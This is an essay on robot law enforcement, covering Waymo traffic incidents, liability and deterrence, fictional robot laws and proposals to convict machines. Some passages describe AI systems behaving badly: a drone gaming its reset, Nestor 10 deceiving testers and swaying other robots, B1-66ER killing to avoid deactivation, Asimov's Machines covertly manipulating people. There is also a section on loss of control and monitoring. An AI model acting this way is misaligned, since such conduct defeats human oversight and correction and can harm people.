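# Enforcing the law on robots, and the danger of capable robots left unmonitored

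## Why ordinary law enforcement fails when the offender is a machine

An enforcement regime is the set of rules, monitoring, powers and penalties that makes a law effective. Most regimes were developed for people, such as a driver whom police can pull over or an operator whom a court can fine or jail. A robot that acts by itself can break the same laws with no such person to stop or punish. Over roughly the past decade, legislators, regulators and legal scholars have proposed substitutes ranging from notices addressed to the manufacturer to penalties for the machine itself.

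A traffic stop in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, made the difficulty widely known. Just after midnight on 27 September 2025, two officers looking for drunk drivers saw a car make an illegal U-turn in front of them. The car stopped when they switched on their flashing lights, but the driver's seat was empty. It was a taxi belonging to Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The officers did not issue a ticket. *'No driver, no hands, no clue'* (Sweeney, 2025) quotes the police department's explanation: "Our citation books don't have a box for 'robot'." Levenson and Rosenhall reported for The New York Times that the officers instead used the car's two-way link to tell a Waymo representative about the turn, and that the representative thanked them before they drove off.

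### The five steps of enforcement

To enforce a law, someone has to detect the violation, attribute it to a person or company, stop the conduct, penalize whoever is responsible and correct the cause. When the offender is a human driver, one officer does most of this at the roadside in a few minutes, and the fine is supposed to correct the driver's behavior. In San Bruno, the roadside stop did not accomplish all of these steps.

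The patrol detected the offence only by luck, since it was there for drunk drivers. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's analysis *AB 1777* (2024) suggests how much goes unseen. San Francisco knew about many of the driverless cars blocking its streets only because people called 911, and the county's transportation authority thought the calls covered a fraction of the cases, most of them coming late at night when few people were about. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, had no reports of these incidents. It required collision and disengagement reports from cars on testing permits but not those in commercial deployment.

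The stop also worked because Waymo designs its cars to pull over when they detect police lights and sirens. The officers relied on a feature the company had chosen to build, and such features sometimes fail. The committee noted documented cases of driverless cars driving away from officers who had stopped them. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, highway patrol officers were slowing traffic to clear debris from a Bay Area freeway on 6 November 2026 when a Waymo tried to get around them. Several officers had to block it with their vehicles.

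The attribution problem in the San Bruno stop was purely legal. Nobody doubted whose car it was, but California law gave police no one to ticket for the turn. A San Bruno sergeant told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday (2025), that police could leave a parking ticket with the vehicle but could ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation. A DMV spokesman later explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) that a citation had to go to a licensed person and counted against that person's licence. Hussain, in *Can driverless cars get tickets?*, points out that Arizona and Texas had years earlier let officers cite the registered owner even with no human in the car, so the same turn in Phoenix could have earned a ticket. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer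 a notice of noncompliance.

There was no sanction because there was nobody to cite. Even a valid ticket may do little when no driver is there to find it. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, November 2026) describes a Waymo driving through San Francisco with a parking ticket stuck to its windshield. Licence points raise a driver's insurance rates and can lead to suspension, but the Assembly committee could not tell how a point would apply to a driverless car.

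The only remaining option was correction, which was entirely up to Waymo because the police had almost no power to require it. The company said it took "immediate steps to address this", and the police said they hoped that reprogramming would prevent more illegal moves.

### Who can answer for a robot

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, uses software to decide what to do, and acts physically. A driverless car is one example. This definition is close to that of the legal scholar Ryan Calo. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) quotes Calo's definition, then widens the word to include software with no body. Much of that software is more clearly called an AI agent, meaning an AI model that takes actions by itself towards a goal, either purely on computers or through a robot.

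The law can act on the manufacturer that builds a robot, the operator that runs it, or the owner that holds title to it. These roles need careful definition when a car has no one in the driver's seat. California's statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), defines the operator of such a car as whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage". Its definition of a manufacturer includes any company that installs the technology in a vehicle someone else built. Waymo fills all three roles for its own taxis, so attributing responsibility is probably about as easy in its case as it will ever be.

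Robot dogs on Hong Kong's pavements are a harder case. In 2026 The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported several injuries and near misses, including one in which a robot stepped on a technology expert's foot with the force of a hammer. A local lawmaker said the operator, the programmer and the manufacturer might be responsible. The barrister Albert Luk added that an anonymous operator could be controlling the machine from another country, which would make investigation nearly impossible.

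After identifying a party, a court still needs legal grounds to hold it accountable. Under fault liability, a manufacturer or operator pays only for harm caused by its carelessness. The court must therefore decide what a careful party would have done and whether the defendant met that standard. This is difficult when the machine learns, because even its designers may be unable to explain how it reached a decision, as Lemley and Casey warn.

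Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm whether or not anyone was at fault. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of enforcement, note that an authority applying this rule needs only to measure the harm. They also see an advantage in that the rule discourages people from doing too much of a risky activity. A taxi company that pays for all the harm its cars cause has a reason to limit how far they drive, while one that pays only for harm caused by carelessness can add careful miles without adding to its liability. *Liability for Robots* proposes combining the two rules by making operators and victims responsible for their own negligence and manufacturers responsible for the remaining accidents, which would reward manufacturers for research into safer machines.

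To convict someone of a crime, the prosecution must prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, and for serious crimes it must usually show a guilty state of mind, such as intent. A robot can do something that would be a crime if a person did it, even though its engineers did not intend it and no court treats the robot as having a mind. Some scholars would punish the robot itself.

### Deterrence, incapacitation and correction

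Deterrence prevents violations by making the expected penalty exceed the gain. If p is the chance of being caught, F the size of the penalty and g the gain from the violation, a penalty deters when

p × F > g.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an illegal U-turn saves a taxi time worth $1 and that police catch one such turn in 200. A $250 fine then has an expected cost of $1.25 per turn, so a driver who compares the two won't make the turn. If police catch only one turn in 500, the expected cost drops to 50 cents and the turn becomes worth making. If the fine is zero, as it was in San Bruno, no amount of policing will deter the turn.

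By the same arithmetic, the fine should equal the harm divided by the chance of detection, a rule Polinsky and Shavell trace to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. If each turn does $2 of harm to other people and one in 200 is detected, the right fine is $400. Drivers then make the turn only when it is worth more to them than the harm it does.

A robotaxi company makes this calculation once for all its cars. Suppose its software makes the turn 100,000 times a year. The company gains $100,000, but police catch 500 of the turns, and 500 fines of $250 total $125,000, so it still does better to forbid the turn. But if the authorities treat those 500 reports as one software fault with one penalty, the penalty must exceed $100,000 to deter the company. The gain is real. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) described cars that had once waited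 politely at stop signs and now drove assertively and bent traffic laws.

Polinsky and Shavell show that when an agent cannot afford a fine, the agent and the principal behind it jointly escape part of the penalty, so the fine should fall on the principal. A robot with no assets is the extreme case. Lemley and Casey argue that legal penalties deter a robot only if its algorithm includes their cost. If it does, they think deterrence could work better on robots than on people, since software can weigh a small chance of a large fine without the quirks of human psychology. But they worry about detection, because a company can hide profitable misconduct inside code that outsiders cannot inspect, and fewer people may need to know about it than in an old-fashioned corporate fraud. Raising fines to compensate for a low chance of detection requires a decent estimate of how many violations go undetected,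 which hardly anyone has for a new technology.

Incapacitation prevents violations by removing the ability to commit them, as when a driver loses a licence or a firm loses its right to operate. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), for example, reported that the DMV took Waymo off the state's freeways in November 2026. Polinsky and Shavell observe that, unlike a deterrent fine, a sanction meant to incapacitate need not grow as the chance of detection shrinks, because the regulator compares the danger it removes with the cost of removing it. Incapacitation can also restrain offenders who do not respond to penalties, so it suits machines. But Lemley and Casey would rarely shut a self-learning robot down for good, because that would remove any useful behaviour it has developed along with the harmful behaviour.

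Correction is the step where robots have a real advantage over people. A fine changes at most one driver's habits, while a software update can change every car in a fleet. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo was voluntarily recalling its software after Texas officials documented at least 19 cases of its cars illegally passing stopped school buses. A bad update also reaches every car, so Lemley and Casey want courts to allow time for testing. They add that an American judge cannot simply order a company's cars to obey the law, because an injunction has to state what the defendant must do. For instance, an order might have to require that a car stop whenever the chance of a pedestrian entering the intersection exceeds 0.2 percent, and somebody would have to choose and defend that threshold.

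### Two dangers

All this assumes that a robot's makers can still switch it off and rewrite its software. Such robots break laws through error, bad design or misuse. For example, the software may fail to recognise a stop sign covered in graffiti, or an owner may alter a car so that it will hit pedestrians rather than endanger the person inside. The harm can be serious, but it happens one incident at a time, and the people in charge can learn from each. Even if police cannot ticket them, driverless cars may also do less harm than human drivers. By Waymo's own figures, which Hussain cites, its cars had 80% fewer injury-causing crashes than human-driven ones over the same distance, as of June 2025.

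In a loss of control, a machine, or the AI agent running it, has become so capable that people can no longer reliably correct or stop it. Fining the manufacturer does not help if the manufacturer cannot change the machine's behaviour. Suspending the company's permit stops the robot only if it still responds to the company's commands. Larger penalties do not solve this, because a firm can lose no more than it owns, and the harm could be far greater.

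Even an off switch can have unexpected effects, as a case from Lemley and Casey shows. Engineers were training a drone to fly towards the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, they turned it off, carried it back in and started again. After a while, the drone began to turn away from the centre and leave when it neared the edge, because leaving had been followed by a quick return to the middle. The engineers worked out the problem and kept control throughout, and the drone was not resisting anyone. Still, it had learned from the way they stopped it, and a far more capable system could find shortcuts that are much harder to spot.

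Monitoring makes ordinary violations more likely to be detected and supplies the evidence for attribution and repair. It can do this even with a delay, since a recording watched a week later may still get the software fixed. But a warning about loss of control is nearly useless once the machine has stopped responding, so that danger requires close monitoring, meaning continuous or frequent observation by someone able to intervene in time.

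With driverless taxis, the company is mostly the one that notices an offence and calls the police. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pulls over, calls cops on juvenile riders who had 'ghost gun'* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Waymo detected a firearm in one of its cars in San Francisco, pulled the car over and alerted emergency services, and that police said they found a loaded assault-style rifle. A company has less reason to report offences by its own software. Polinsky and Shavell's remedy is to reward self-reporting with a fine just below the expected penalty for keeping quiet. In the U-turn example, that would mean a certain fine of $1.20 instead of a one-in-200 chance of a $250 fine. But a company can report only what it knows about, and Lemley and Casey caution that when a robot has taught itself a behaviour, possibly nobody knows anything is wrong.

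## Robot laws and their enforcement in fiction

Writers imagined robots that nobody could stop long before police officers had to deal with driverless cars. The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, published in 1920 and in English in 1923. The play ends with the robots killing almost everyone on Earth. Later writers gave their robots laws, and then had to work out who would enforce them.

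### A revolt with no law to stop it

Čapek's robots are living workers made of artificial flesh. A factory on a remote island makes them in vats and ships them all over the world. The early ones feel nothing. Domin, the general manager, offers to have his robot typist cut open to convince a visitor that she isn't human. The typist doesn't object and says only that she would "cease to move". Ten years later robots are everywhere. People have armed them against rioting workers, governments have sent them to war, and a newspaper reports that robot soldiers have killed more than 700,000 people in one occupied territory.

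Nobody regulates any of this. Universities petition for limits on production, because people have stopped having children, but the shareholders refuse and the governments want bigger armies. The nearest thing to a robot law is a strict factory order to send any robot to the stamping mill for destruction if it throws down whatever it is holding and gnashes its teeth. This happens now and then, and the managers think it is a mechanical fault.

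A robot called Radius has an attack, smashes some statues and tells Domin's wife, Helena, that he wants to be master over people. Dr Gall, the factory's head of physiology, examines him by pricking his hand with a needle, listening to his heart, and telling him that the mill will grind him to powder. Radius trembles, then relaxes when Gall tells him he will be spared. Gall decides that Radius is hardly a robot any longer and warns that keeping him is dangerous. But Helena feels sorry for Radius. She has already written to her husband asking him to waive the order, and her influence is enough to override both the factory's rule and Gall's warning.

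A manifesto soon orders robots everywhere to kill all people and then return to work. The robots outnumber people by at least a thousand to one and have already seized the weapons, railways and ships. The managers' only remaining leverage is the secret manuscript that explains how to make more robots. They plan to sail away with it and dictate terms, but Helena burned it that morning. Under siege, they argue about whose fault it is, though almost nobody is left to hold anyone to account. One of them blames the robots, while the architect, Alquist, blames everyone at the factory, including himself. Gall confesses that he secretly altered the robots to make them more human, and Helena says he did it because she asked him to. The robots spare only Alquist, because he works with his hands.

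### Asimov's Three Laws

Isaac Asimov, the American writer whose robot laws became the most famous, was tired of stories in which robots turned on their makers, so he built safeguards into his fictional robots. His story *Runaround* (1942) was the first to state all three of his laws. The First Law forbids a robot to injure people or to stand by while they come to harm. The Second Law makes it obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law makes it protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two.

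In principle, these laws need no police, because a robot's brain will not let it knowingly break them. Problems arise from how the robot weighs one law against another. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, most of the stories are about a conflict between two of the laws, and many of those conflicts come from increasingly sophisticated interpretations of the word "harm".

In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury send a robot named Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. They give the order casually, so the Second Law pushes him towards the pool only moderately. Speedy was expensive, so his makers gave him an unusually strong Third Law, which pushes him away from the danger around the pool. He ends up circling at the distance where the two laws balance, while the men wait for selenium they need to stay alive. One of them walks out into danger so that the First Law overrides the other two.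 An inspector checking Speedy's conduct against the laws would have found no violation.

In a later story, "The Evitable Conflict", the Machines, computers that run the world's economy, extend the First Law from individual people to humanity as a whole. They conclude that humanity would suffer without them, so they arrange small business setbacks for people who oppose them. The story treats this as benevolent, but people can no longer correct the Machines, and for a long time they don't notice that they have lost control. Asimov later named this principle the Zeroth Law, and in *Foundation and Earth* (1986) he had a robot admit that it was unworkable, because a robot can judge an injury to a person but not to humanity, which is "an abstraction".

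### The search for Nestor 10

"Little Lost Robot" (1947) is about tampering with the laws. At Hyper Base, a research station on an asteroid, scientists work near gamma radiation that people can stand for a while but that destroys a robot's brain almost at once. Ordinary robots kept rushing in to rescue the scientists and being destroyed, so the manufacturer supplied a few robots with only the half of the First Law that forbids injuring people. These robots may let someone come to harm. The company and the base keep this secret because the public would be outraged.

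One of these robots, Nestor 10, irritates a researcher named Gerald Black, who swears at him and tells him to get lost. Nestor 10 takes this literally and hides among 62 normal robots that look exactly like him.

Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, explains the danger with an example. A robot could drop a heavy weight over a person without breaking its First Law, because it knows it can catch the weight in time. Once the weight is falling, the robot could decide not to catch it and let the person die, because its First Law no longer requires it to prevent harm.

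Calvin first proposes destroying all 63 robots. TV Tropes, a fan-written guide to plots, notes that the others refuse because of the expense, and New Haven Review's *Isaac Asimov* puts the cost to the company in the millions. Existing equipment could pick out the unusual brain, but the company would have to share its designs with the people running the analysis and thinks doing so would ruin it. So Calvin has to find Nestor 10 through questions and experiments.

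In the first experiment, a weight falls towards a seated man and a beam pushes it aside at the last moment. All 63 robots rush forward to save him, because the normal robots have to and Nestor 10, who doesn't, knows what they would do and copies them.

Calvin then runs electric cables across the robots' path that would destroy any robot crossing them. The First Law outranks the Third, so normal robots should still cross, while Nestor 10 should stay put to save himself. This time none of the robots moves. Calvin interviews them again, and according to LitCharts' *Little Lost Robot*, one explains that a robot destroyed on the way would save nobody and couldn't prevent any future harm. He says one of the robots suggested this when they were talking the night before, but he can't say which one.

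For the last experiment, Calvin sits under the weight herself and tells the robots that the rays between her and them are gamma rays, though they are harmless infrared. The normal robots believe her and, by their new reasoning, stay put. Nestor 10, who learned at Hyper Base to tell the two kinds of radiation apart, sees that the rays are harmless and jumps up, forgetting for a moment that the others can't see this. LitCharts' *Nestor 10 Quotes in I, Robot* includes the story's line about his mistake, "His very superiority caught him."

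Nestor 10 then tries to attack Calvin, because he has been ordered to stay lost and she knows where he is. Shmoop's *I, Robot "Little Lost Robot" Summary* notes that even half of the First Law keeps him from really attacking her, but Black panics and kills him with gamma rays. Kallner, who is in charge of the base, agrees to destroy the other modified robots, which makes this the only regime discussed here that corrects the cause.

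### Harsher regimes

Osamu Tezuka's manga *Astro Boy*, which began in the early 1950s, has a longer code known as the Robot Law. Robots may never hurt or kill people. They also may not leave the country without permission, change their faces to pass as someone else, or rebuild a robot that people have scrapped. These extra rules make robots easier to trace and their destruction final. Nestor 10 would have broken them just by hiding.

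Enforcement in *Astro Boy* is fairly informal. People usually discover a problem after a robot has done some damage. Professor Ochanomizu, the head of the Ministry of Science, then decides what to do and often sends Astro, himself a robot. Robots that won't surrender are usually destroyed. As in Asimov's stories, though, most of the protection has to be built into the robot. EBSCO's *Astro Boy* describes a darker version of Astro named Atlas, who has a program called the Omega Factor that lets a robot ignore the basic rules against hurting or killing. The law also protects robots. After Astro's maker sells him to a robot circus with a cruel owner, Ochanomizu uses a robot rights law to remove him.

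In Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968), the basis for the film *Blade Runner*, androids have no rights. They work for colonists on Mars, and some kill their owners and flee to Earth, where they are banned. They look human, so the San Francisco police rely on a test of empathy. A bounty hunter attaches a sensor to the suspect's cheek, shines a light into one eye and asks about disturbing situations, many of them involving cruelty to animals. A human's face flushes and eye muscles tighten before there is time to think. An android may give the right answer, but its body reacts too weakly or too late. The bounty hunter who gives the test also judges the result and shoots the suspect if he decides it is an android. He is paid $1,000 for each android he kills and nothing for finding that a suspect is human.

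Dick gives reasons to distrust the test. Psychiatrists suspect that a few mentally ill people with flattened emotions would fail it, in which case a bounty hunter would kill a human. The androids' manufacturer exploits that doubt after the hunter Rick Deckard correctly identifies Rachael Rosen as an android. It tells him that she is human and grew up on a spaceship. He almost accepts that his test is worthless, but then he asks one more question and notices that her reaction comes late.

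"The Second Renaissance", part of the animated anthology *The Animatrix* (2003), depicts the trial of a robot. The owner of a household robot, B1-66ER, wants it deactivated. According to the fan-written Matrix Wiki's *B1-66ER*, the robot kills him, several of his chihuahuas and the man who was to deactivate it. At its murder trial in New York, B1-66ER pleads self-defence, saying it did not want to die. The prosecution argues that people have a right to destroy their own property, and the court orders the robot's destruction.

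The trial is odd because there is no reason to try B1-66ER for murder if it is property, and if it has the kind of mind that can commit murder, its plea of self-defence deserves an answer. After the verdict, people and robots riot together, and governments set out to destroy every intelligent machine and arrest the people who sympathise with them. The surviving machines establish their own country, the human nations attack it with nuclear weapons, and the machines win the war.

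### One culprit, a good test and a fear of death

The hunts and trials in these stories mostly depend on the offender being one particular machine. In a driverless taxi fleet, every car can run the same software. If one car makes an illegal U-turn, the others will probably make it too in the same conditions, and scrapping the first car won't prevent that. Taking the whole fleet off the road would be an ordinary recall, whereas in "The Second Renaissance" removing all the machines is an atrocity. Even in "Little Lost Robot", the problem spreads beyond one robot. By the second experiment, Nestor 10 has persuaded the other 62 robots to behave differently. Destroying him doesn't undo that, and they might now leave a real person to die.

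Calvin and Deckard also need a test they can trust. Suppose Calvin had one that caught a modified robot 95% of the time and wrongly picked out 5% of normal ones. Among 62 normal robots it would pick out about three, so Nestor 10 would probably be one of four suspects. Destroying four robots is much better than destroying 63, but the same error rate would be intolerable for Deckard, whose suspects may be people. These figures also assume that the offender isn't trying to pass as normal. Nestor 10 beat one experiment by copying the other robots and the next by persuading them to copy him. Calvin finally caught him by using a difference between him and the others that he had forgotten, and that method would be unlikely to work twice.

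The threat of destruction deters only a machine that minds being destroyed. Čapek's robot typist doesn't mind, and Radius rebels even though he does. Gall thinks he caused the revolt by changing the robots in ways that made some of them more sensitive. B1-66ER kills its owner because he has decided to destroy it, and the killing can't make its penalty any worse. The case lacks what economists call marginal deterrence, a worse penalty for a worse offence, which gives an offender a reason to stop at the lesser one. Dick's androids are in the same position. The police will kill them for being on Earth, so they lose nothing by shooting first, and one of them badly wounds Deckard's predecessor as bounty hunter.

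### Whether fiction shapes fear or policy

Stories like these have supplied much of the vocabulary. Human Rights Watch has called autonomous weapons "killer robots" in seeking to ban them. *The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts* (Wein, 1992), a law review article on automation, opens with Dr Frankenstein and his monster, and the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots also mentions Frankenstein. This doesn't prove that the stories changed what anyone proposed, because a lawyer who already worries about machines may simply use the example every reader knows.

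In a survey of Americans for a 2018 article, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that people who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films may have caused some of that opposition, but people who are uneasy about armed machines may also choose different films, and we can't distinguish these explanations from a correlation alone.

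Japan is the usual example of fiction making people less afraid of robots, and commentators often credit *Astro Boy* and similar comics with the country's relaxed attitude. But Japanese firms that brought in industrial robots also kept their workers on, often in more skilled jobs, which gave those workers a better reason to like robots than the comics did.

The roboticist Robin Murphy and the systems engineer David Woods argued in 2009 that the Three Laws had shaped what the public expects of robots. They observed that journalists constantly judged real robots by the laws and that even surgeons had discussed robotic surgery in those terms. When the film *I, Robot* came out in 2004, the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of AI, set up a website called "Three Laws Unsafe" to counter the idea that such laws would keep people safe. Murphy and Woods did not measure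 the laws' effect on public expectations. The stories probably affect which dangers people think of first, but there is little evidence that they have changed actual rules.

### Why engineers can't build the Three Laws

Murphy and Woods objected on practical grounds that nobody could build a robot that obeyed the laws as written. To follow the First Law, a robot would have to recognise people without fail, judge their intentions and understand its surroundings. Armies were also buying robots designed to break that law. The Second Law requires a robot to understand ordinary speech, which was beyond AI in 2009. Many robots didn't follow even the Third Law, the easiest of the three. Engineers had known since the 1960s how to stop a remotely driven robot from crashing into things, but many expensive robots lacked the feature because the extra sensors cost money.

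Some of this has dated, because AI models now handle open-ended conversation well and developers have begun to write rules for robots in plain language. But a robot that understands the word "harm" still has to predict what its actions will do, and Speedy went wrong even though he understood his orders. Asimov knew this and built his plots on the gap between how the laws were supposed to make robots behave and how they did behave. Murphy and Woods credit him with exploiting that gap cleverly.

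Their deeper objection was that the laws make the robot responsible for safety and leave out the people who design and deploy it. Woods complained in Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) that "our cultural view of robots has always been anti-people, pro-robot". They proposed three replacement laws. The first forbids people to deploy a robot unless the whole system of robot and humans meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to people according to their roles. For example, it might ignore a hacker, or ask someone who gives an order beyond their authority to have a superior confirm it. The third says a robot should have enough independence to protect itself, provided it can smoothly hand control to someone else.

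These laws would give an enforcer something to check. Murphy and Woods wanted robots to carry recorders like an aircraft's black box, and to stop or return home if they lost their signal. They also thought their own profession was too willing to act without permission and apologize afterward. In 1995 a team from Carnegie Mellon University set out from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles in a self-driving car without all the necessary permits, and was stopped in Kansas.

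They argued that after an accident, people treat a robot as a device and look for whoever set it up badly or failed to stop it. The law likewise treats a robot as a product and holds its owner or manufacturer liable for what it does. They found it hard to imagine this changing unless robots gained their own legal status, somewhat as corporations have.

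## The proposal to punish robots themselves

Some legal scholars would give machines a legal status, at least so that courts could convict them of crimes. They often discuss a case involving a machine without a body, a shopping program that two artists, Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, wrote for an exhibition in St. Gallen, Switzerland.

### The program that bought ecstasy

The artists, who work as !Mediengruppe Bitnik, called their program the Random Darknet Shopper. Each week it had $100 in bitcoin to spend on Agora, an online black market. It picked an item at random, paid for it and gave the seller the gallery's address. The gallery displayed whatever arrived. TechRadar's *Robot seized and released after buying ecstasy online* lists fire-brigade master keys, a Sprite can cut open to hold cash and a Lord of the Rings e-book collection. The program also bought a scan of a Hungarian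 passport and ten ecstasy pills.

Sophos' *Police seize robot and its shopping* (2015) reports that the public prosecutor's office seized the whole work on 12 January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed, to keep the drugs from endangering anyone. The artists spent three months expecting a charge of drug possession. Gorton's *Police release MDMA-buying online art bot without charge* (2015) reports that the prosecutor dropped the case in April because having the ecstasy had been a reasonable way to start a public debate. The authorities destroyed the pills and returned everything else. Digital Trends quoted a police spokesperson as saying that the artists had never meant to sell or take the drug, "so we didn't punish them".

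Only the artists risked prosecution, although headlines said that police had arrested and released a robot. Smoljo accepted responsibility for everything the program did, according to ZME Science. In their defence, Weisskopf told Vice that possession usually means drugs in somebody's pocket, and that she and Smoljo had never possessed the pills.

The artists' random buyer would have been a weak test of whether a machine can commit a crime. They had sent it into a market full of illegal goods, so a drug purchase was easy to foresee, and the program made no judgement that a court could condemn. Nextgov's *A Brief History of Robot Law* (2016) describes a less predictable case in Amsterdam. A Twitter bot belonging to a web developer, Jeffry van der Goot, remixed random phrases from his account and posted what looked like a death threat against a local fashion show. He said he had neither meant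 nor expected this. The police didn't charge him, but he disabled the bot at their request, which incapacitated it without a conviction.

### Hallevy's analogy with corporations

Gabriel Hallevy, a law professor at Ono Academic College in Israel, is probably the best-known advocate of convicting machines. He set out his view in a 2010 article and a 2013 book, *When Robots Kill*. He sees no reason to exempt a machine that commits a forbidden act with the state of mind the offence requires, even if the machine doesn't understand good and evil.

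Hallevy's main precedent is the corporation. A company has no feelings or conscience, yet courts convict companies and sentence them separately from their employees. In Reason's *Roombas in the Big House?*, Hallevy said this liability is part of a deal in which companies also get basic rights, such as the right to sue people, and that AI could have a similar deal. He also argues that people feel less secure when anyone is not subject to criminal law.

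Hallevy would still convict people in the easier cases. Someone who programs a machine to commit a crime is the guilty party, like an adult who sends a five-year-old to deliver drugs. Someone who uses a machine carelessly can be guilty of an offence that a reasonable person would have foreseen.

The analogy with corporations has a weak point, because a company is made up of people and an AI system may not be. A court can treat an employee's intent as the company's own. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that there aren't always people whose intent a court could attribute to an AI system. The people in a company can also read the judgment, worry about the fine and change how the company behaves.

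It is also unclear what the usual punishments would mean for software. A fine requires money, and a robot owns nothing. In *Will Punishing Robots Become Imperative in the Future?*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020) suggest that a driverless taxi could keep part of each fare in case of an accident, or carry its own insurance at a price that depends on its safety record. But the taxi's owner would otherwise keep that money, so the owner would be paying the fine in advance.

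Imprisonment would mean switching the machine off or locking it away for a time. As Reason notes, a disabled robot can't kill again. But a program doesn't suffer from a year in storage. It can restart exactly where it stopped, and it will be just as dangerous if nobody has altered it. Hallevy proposes reprogramming it, which he counts as rehabilitation. Reprogramming might well remove the danger, but an engineer can do it without a trial.

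A death sentence would mean deleting the software or shutting it down for good. A court would have to decide whether the offender was one robot or every copy of its software. Lemley and Casey hope that developers will back up learning systems regularly, in which case deletion might not be final. They mention that Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up fascist views from people online, lost everything it had learned when Microsoft shut it down.

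### Abbott and Sarch's three questions

Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch, who teach law at the University of Surrey, defend the idea against many of its critics and then reject it. They concentrate on what they call Hard AI Crime, in which a machine does something that would be criminal for a person, but no identifiable person is criminally at fault. For example, two expert programmers might each write part of a driverless car's software. The two parts might then interact in a way neither programmer could reasonably have foreseen, causing the car to deliberately hit people in striped shirts.

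They ask whether punishing the machine would do any good, whether it would be just, and whether something else would work better.

Abbott and Sarch accept that punishing a machine probably won't deter it or other machines, because nobody builds them to respond to criminal penalties. It could still deter people, since a company that might lose a valuable system has a reason to design it carefully. In principle, engineers could also build a machine that changes its behaviour after a conviction, but Abbott and Sarch think programming it to obey the criminal law from the start would probably work better.

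One difficulty is that the owner's loss depends on what the machine is worth, which may have little to do with the harm. If a delivery robot worth $2,000 breaks someone's leg, scrapping it costs the owner $2,000. If a court instead deletes the software that runs a whole fleet, the same broken leg might cost the company millions. A judge can fit a fine to the harm much more easily.

A conviction could also show victims that the state takes their injuries seriously. The law professor Christina Mulligan has argued that people harmed by a robot may need revenge on it to feel satisfied. Abbott and Sarch give this some weight, partly because many robots look and act human enough for people to blame them, and people may lose respect for a legal system that ignores what they see as wrongdoing. But they warn that punishing machines to satisfy public anger would be close to mob justice and might encourage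 people to treat one another badly.

The second question is whether punishing a robot would be just. A court should not punish anyone more than they deserve, even if doing so would prevent other crimes. Abbott and Sarch think this limit doesn't protect today's machines, which have no feelings or welfare to sacrifice. They leave aside the conscious machines of science fiction. The harder objection is that criminal law condemns those who could have weighed the reasons against an act and went ahead anyway. The law excuses young children and some people with severe mental illness because they can't do this, and a machine seems to be in the same position.

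Abbott and Sarch offer three replies:

- A court could attribute a developer's or user's guilty mind to the machine, as it does with companies. This fails in the hard cases, where nobody has a guilty mind.
- Lawmakers could create strict liability crimes that only machines can commit. Critics object that such crimes brand innocent people as wrongdoers, which matters less for a machine. But even these crimes require a voluntary act, usually meaning a movement guided by conscious thought, so lawmakers would have to change that rule or impose a duty on machines to avoid harm.
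- Courts could define a machine's intent and knowledge by what it does.

They develop the last reply using the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman. A driver who intends to hit a pedestrian watches for the chance and adjusts course if the pedestrian moves, while a driver who merely foresees a collision doesn't. A court could look for the same pattern in a driverless car. It could say that the car knew a fact if it reported the fact when asked, acted on it and changed its plans when the evidence changed. A machine that could take people's interests into account but acted as if they hardly mattered would show "insufficient regard" for them, which is how many theorists define criminal culpability.

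Some cases would still be hard to classify. Suppose a car drives more reliably with fewer shadows on the street, so it hits pedestrians to get rid of their shadows. Abbott and Sarch suspect that this counts as intentional because hitting people is the car's means to another goal, just as killing a relative for an inheritance is intentional. To apply the test, a court would need records of what the car detected and how it responded. A modern AI agent can also answer questions about its plans, but its account of why it acted may be wrong.

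A sceptic could object that some person is always to blame if investigators look hard enough. Abbott and Sarch answer that looking that hard would be harmful, because the state would have to criminalise momentary lapses of attention and search through a company's internal affairs after every accident. Another objection is that destroying a robot punishes its innocent owner. They reply that imprisoning a parent also hurts the children, and that a court could order something milder, such as reprogramming.

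### Whether a machine can suffer a punishment

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defined punishment as involving pain or "other consequences normally considered unpleasant". If a machine can't find anything unpleasant, punishing it may seem impossible.

Abbott and Sarch stress the word "normally" in Hart's definition of punishment. The Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik wanted to go to prison to advance his politics, but his sentence was still a punishment. This is a fair reading of Hart, but Breivik, unlike a car, was capable of suffering in prison.

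Abbott and Sarch next reply that something can be bad for a thing that feels nothing. Drought is bad for a tree, and the philosopher Philippa Foot held that we can judge how well a plant is doing by what its kind of life requires. Perhaps destruction is bad for a machine in a similar sense. Another philosopher, Joel Feinberg, denied that plants have interests, because interests require at least some beliefs and desires. Abbott and Sarch don't settle the dispute. The comparison with plants seems too broad, because a dishwasher also has functions it can perform well or badly, and unplugging a dishwasher doesn't punish it.

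The proposal is more convincing when it separates conviction from punishment. A court could declare that a machine had committed an offence and then sentence people who had agreed to answer for the machine. Victims would get an official condemnation, and nobody would have to pretend that the machine was suffering. But if people serve the sentence, it might be simpler to hold them responsible without convicting the machine.

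### The alternatives to convicting a machine

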